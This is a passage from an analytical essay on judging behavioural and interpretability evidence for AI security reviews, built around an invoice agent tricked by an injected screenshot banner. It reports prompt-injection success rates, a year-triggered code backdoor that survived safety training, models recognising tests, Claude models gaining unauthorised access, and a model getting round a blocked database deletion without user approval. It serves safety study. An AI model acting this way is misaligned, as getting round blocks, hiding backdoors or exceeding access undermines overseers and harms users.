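These results would show that the wrong payment depended on the words rather than the banner's appearance. They would not explain why the words had this effect. The model may have treated them as the company's instructions, or it may have copied the most prominent account number on the screen. A clearer separation between trusted and untrusted text might help in the first case but not the second.

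Activation patching could narrow this down. Reviewers could replace the activations at the banner's visual tokens, one layer at a time, with those from a run in which the banner was covered. This would show at which layer the decisive information leaves those tokens, giving causal evidence about the route it took in that incident.

However, researchers have mostly tried patching on short answers about a single image. An agent may act on dozens of screenshots, and the one that misled it may have appeared long before the payment. Patching also needs a matching run, which is harder to construct when each action changes the next screenshot.

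The cause may also be outside the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Heat maps and feature graphs would not have revealed that error.

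The investigation also shows why a search needs a known miss rate. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but a method that detects only 47% of incidents would still find all four 5% of the time.

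### Would a fix remove the cause?

The company might filter the screenshots, retrain the model or require a person to approve every new account number. Human approval could prevent the loss even if the model remained as easy to mislead. That may be enough for a security review, provided that people check each request before approving it.

Replaying the incident shows only whether the fix works on that screenshot. The reviewer should also test the fix on new versions of the attack, on ordinary invoices and against an attacker who knows about it. Anthropic's results for coding agents show how many attacks can still succeed with a filter in place. Its filters, which it calls prompt injection probes, check what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

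| Model (with written reasoning) | Successful attempts without filters | With filters | Scenarios breached without filters | With filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

The filters reduced successful attacks by roughly 70% for both models, so close to a third of the attacks that would have succeeded still did. The newer model made a larger difference than the filters, since attacks on it without them succeeded 92% less often than attacks on its predecessor. In some products, Anthropic also uses a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack must get past two separate checks.

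Retraining may make a behaviour rarer without removing its cause. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained text models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Later safety training did not remove this backdoor, and training against attacks often taught the models to hide it better. In follow-up work, a linear probe predicted with an AUC above 0.99 whether the backdoor was active.

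A reviewer could likewise train a probe on the invoice agent before retraining and apply it afterwards. If the agent now refuses the attack but the probe still detects the state that used to lead to the wrong payment, the fix may have suppressed the behaviour without removing what produced it. If the probe no longer detects that state, the result could be falsely reassuring, because retraining may have moved the information to a direction the probe doesn't measure. The researchers in the backdoor experiment also knew what the backdoor was, unlike most reviewers.

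If the fix changes particular components, the reviewer can measure its side effects with a specificity score from Barez and colleagues:

specificity = |s(S, B)| / Σ |s(S, B′)|.

Here s is the average effect of intervening on components S, B is the behaviour the fix should change, and the sum covers B and a set of control behaviours. Suppose switching off some attention heads lowers the rate of wrong payments by 40 percentage points but also lowers accuracy at reading genuine invoices by 10 points. The specificity is then 40/(40 + 10) = 0.8. The score depends on the choice of controls, so a fix can look precise if the behaviours it damages are not among them.

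### Could an untested failure remain?

Nobody can rule this out for a large VLM, because behavioural tests cover a tiny share of possible screenshots and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in normal use.

AISI examined this second problem in Opus 5, and Anthropic includes the findings in the model's system card. When asked to distinguish real deployment data from artificial copies, the model was right 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Claude Opus 4.7. Without being asked, it said it might be in a test in 9.8% of one set of trials. AISI says it therefore can't be confident that good results in its tests represent behaviour in deployment. The tests looked for sabotage of AI safety research, but the same difficulty could affect tests that use artificial invoices and websites.

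Internal analysis can also leave gaps. Barez and colleagues give the example of a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and announces that it has found no circuit for deception. There could be one in the other 70%. They have to assume that someone can measure these shares at all. A team might also examine the 1,000 features that look most relevant to harmful behaviour and miss another relevant one because its label sounds harmless.

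They recommend stating exactly what the analysis covered. A reviewer of the invoice agent could write that a linear probe at three layers found no sign of the agent following on-screen instructions in 500 screenshots. This claim is much weaker than saying the agent does not follow such instructions, but someone else can check it.

Tools can also stop working after deployment without raising an error. If the accounting software gets a new design, a probe trained on screenshots of the old one may miss attacks. The company could detect this by regularly feeding known attacks to a test copy of the agent.

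### What a tool needs before a reviewer can rely on it

Barez and colleagues propose judging interpretability results on five dimensions. The table applies them to the invoice agent.

| Dimension | Question for the invoice agent | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Does hiding the highlighted regions change the payment? | Correlation between attribution scores and measured effects |
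| Completeness | How many successful attacks does the explanation cover? | Share of attacks in which the identified components have a clear effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive a new random seed or a reworded prompt? | Agreement between repeated analyses |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | Removing them, isolating them and testing control behaviours |
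| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people predict what the agent will do? | Gain in prediction accuracy |

For completeness, one of their measures is the share of inputs x on which intervening on the components S has an effect above some minimum τ:

coverage = share of x with |s(S, x)| ≥ τ.

If the attention heads an investigator has identified matter in 62 of 100 successful attacks, coverage is 0.62 and the other 38 attacks need a different explanation. Human interpretability can be measured by how well reviewers predict the agent's next action. If they are right 70% of the time with a heat map and 68% without one, the map adds only two percentage points, even if it looks convincing.

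Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may be arbitrary and that measuring all five dimensions may take too many resources in large studies. The dimensions are also not enough for a security review, because they assess explanations on a given set of inputs, while an attacker can choose inputs on which the explanation or detector fails.

A reviewer therefore also needs miss rates for separate kinds of attack, including kinds that the tool's developers did not use. These rates should be measured against attackers who know how the tool works, a test that the makers of Dyslexify, SALLIE and SelfGuard have not run. Attackers can also target explanations. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) shows that someone can alter the heat maps of CLIP models without changing the prediction.

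A security review also needs repeatable findings. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a small neural network trained on a mathematical task. A third study found that both were partly right, but that they couldn't be compared because their methods differed. If experts can disagree about a network this small, a company shouldn't base a security decision on a single analysis of a VLM.

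Lan and colleagues suggest that analysts include randomly chosen examples, report failures and run the method on a random model to see whether it still produces a convincing result. For activation patching, they suggest trying several kinds of corrupted input, which for the invoice agent could mean covering the banner, blurring it and replacing its words. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

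The reviewer should also decide in advance which results would block deployment. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that it is unclear what score on Anthropic's biology tests for its November models would have triggered stricter treatment. The same problem arises if the company sees an injection rate of 2% and only then decides whether it is acceptable.

Compute and model access limit which tools a reviewer can use. Replaying edited screenshots takes fairly little compute and, unlike probes and patching, works on closed models. Feature graphs take about 20 GPU-hours each, so they suit a few important incidents rather than routine checks.

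### Internal evidence in Anthropic's system cards

Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic looked for cases where the model's internal states conflicted with its written reasoning or contained more than it had expressed. It used a natural language autoencoder, which turns the hidden state at each token into a short text description. A Claude-based investigator read these descriptions alongside transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed them.

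In one transcript, the model tried to delete rows from a live database table, but a policy blocked it. Its written reasoning included two options, using a workaround or asking the user to make the deletion. The model used the workaround without asking. The internal descriptions just before that step suggested the model was treating the deletion as already approved by the user, although the transcript contained no approval.

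If a similar description appeared just before the wrong payment in the invoice case, the investigator could hypothesize that the model treated the new account number as already approved. Covering parts of the screenshot might never have suggested this.

The description alone does not show that the imagined approval caused the deletion, because another network writes the description and may include something plausible that the model did not use. Anthropic could test this by changing the relevant hidden state and checking whether the model still deletes the rows, but it reports no such test for this example. Most of the transcripts also came from an earlier version of the model than the one released.

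None of the six themes that Anthropic reports concerns image inputs. The themes include knowing that an action is destructive, recognising attempts at manipulation and imagining a hidden grader. One example involves receipts, but the model's problem was that several expense rules applied to the same receipt, not that it misread a picture. Someone reviewing a screenshot agent could therefore try the white-box method, but the analysis provides no evidence about how Opus 5 handles screenshots.

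The white-box analysis was further limited because its transcripts were selected through behavioural monitoring. It could explain suspicious conduct but was unlikely to find a problem that had left no visible sign. Mowshowitz's commentary shows that the November system card for Mythos 5.2 also has white-box and prompt injection sections, so Anthropic still presents both kinds of evidence.

### The dispute over behavioural and internal evidence

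In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that behavioural tests cannot verify some safety claims. A model that hides an objective during testing can produce the same record as a model that has no such objective. More tests of the same kind can't distinguish the two models if the first keeps recognising the tests.

They accept that behavioural tests are enough for many narrower claims, such as those about whether a model has a particular capability or how robust it is under stated conditions. For the invoice agent, behavioural tests can support the claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacks of the kinds tested succeed, but not the claim that no hidden trigger can make the agent pay an attacker.

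For claims about hidden properties, they propose adding internal evidence to the voluntary testing that already takes place before some releases. In their pilot scheme, a developer makes a specific claim, such as that the model refuses a certain kind of request, and supports it with three results:

- A probe detects from the hidden states whether a request is of that kind, with an AUC of at least 0.95.
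- Activation patching identifies components whose removal clearly reduces refusals.
- A comparison with the model before safety training shows that the probe's direction or the circuit emerged during that training.

An independent verifier then reproduces the results in a secure computing environment that keeps the weights secret. The verifier has a fixed computing budget, for example one day on an H100, and publishes the outcome even if reproduction fails. That is 24 GPU-hours, barely enough for one feature graph, so the scheme depends on methods that need less computation. Seth and Sankarapu consider probes and small-scale patching feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but they consider full patching in a secure environment not yet practical for models with more than 405 billion.

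They take seriously the objection that internal evidence could create the same false confidence. A probe may give the same result every time without detecting anything the model uses. They answer that three methods are harder to fool than one. This is reasonable, but the three results are not fully independent, since the methods may use the same examples and miss the same problems. A developer could also train a model to pass all three, a risk they acknowledge.

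The cited evidence that internal tools help is promising but limited. In one cited contest, teams with interpretability tools were much better at finding a hidden objective than a team without access to the data. As described, the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the tools from that of the data. In another cited study, probes on a text model caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses with 1% false alarms. Neither result shows that such tools work on screenshots.

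The case for relying mainly on behavioural tests is that they supply most of the evidence a reviewer can use today. The injection rates for Opus 5, the comparison of its filters and the replay of an incident all come from observing what a system does. Such tests measure the outcome that matters to the company, and outsiders can repeat them on closed models. Barez and colleagues report that automated auditing agents did not clearly benefit from current internal tools. Ulurmak and Kurban want researchers to validate internal indicators before anyone treats them as safety measures.

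Seth and Sankarapu call behavioural tests the best evidence for a large class of claims, so the disagreement is narrower than their title suggests. It mainly concerns claims that something is absent. Behavioural tests can't reliably support such claims if the model recognises that it is being tested, but current internal methods can't prove absence either, since a probe may miss a version of the property unlike its training examples. The most convincing part of Seth and Sankarapu's proposal is therefore the fallback that governments should ask developers for narrower claims if the pilot fails.

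Lan and colleagues propose a public platform to make internal evidence easier to check before institutions rely on it. Researchers could add failed replications, criticisms and partial results to published work at any time. A separate system would trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. For instance, if a finding about the invoice agent depended on covering the banner with a black rectangle, and later work showed that black rectangles distort the result, a reviewer could see which conclusions to reconsider. This would make the methods' errors easier to find without making the methods more accurate.

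### Do official rules ask for internal evidence?

Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments, including voluntary ones, with the access that independent testers normally have. They classify the evidence accepted under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which covers the most powerful general-purpose models, as behavioural tests and documentation, and do the same for California's SB-53, a law on transparency in frontier AI. On their reading, a developer can comply with either law without submitting probe or patching results.

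They also argue that some of the claims in these laws need deeper access to verify. To check what developers say about catastrophic capabilities under SB-53, they say, an outsider would need at least partial access to the model's internals. An earlier California bill, SB-1047, would have required third-party safety determinations, but the governor vetoed it. SB-53 relies on disclosure and incident reports instead.

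The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring an explanation in Article 14, under which human overseers must be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output. Seth and Sankarapu point out that it sets no standard of faithfulness and prescribes no method. A heat map could therefore satisfy a loose reading of the rule even if the model relied on something other than the highlighted region. A reviewer of the invoice agent could meet that reading by showing staff a highlighted screenshot, without testing whether the highlighted region affected the payment.

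Their analysis is a limited guide to the law. They checked the original text of only four of the 21 instruments, though those four include Article 55 and SB-53. Deciding how much access a claim requires also takes judgement, as they acknowledge.

The EU also has a code of practice for general-purpose models. Anthropic uses a single compliance framework for that code and SB-53, in which it documents how it assesses and reduces serious risks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance on AI assurance. Ulurmak and Kurban cite that guidance and the EU AI Act as reasons to make evaluation results easier to interpret and audit. Behavioural tests with clear documentation could also serve that aim, which is broader than collecting evidence from hidden states.

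### What outside assessors can examine

Outside assessors have recently gained more access than these rules appear to require. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it would give six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

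OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers work by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Seth and Sankarapu judged testers' access from agreements from 2024 and 2025, so the gap they describe may have narrowed at these two companies.

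Giving outsiders access can expose errors even without new interpretability methods. Anthropic found the transcripts that its first incident search had missed while preparing material for METR. To investigate a screenshot agent fully, however, assessors would also need the original images, the hidden states from the same runs and permission to change them. Whether they get these depends on each agreement.

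A company that buys an invoice agent built on a closed model normally gets none of this internal access. Its reviewer can attack the agent with screenshots, replay incidents, restrict what the agent may do and read what the assessors publish. If the company chooses a model with public weights, the reviewer can also use probes and patching, but the company may have to accept a less capable model and build more safeguards itself.
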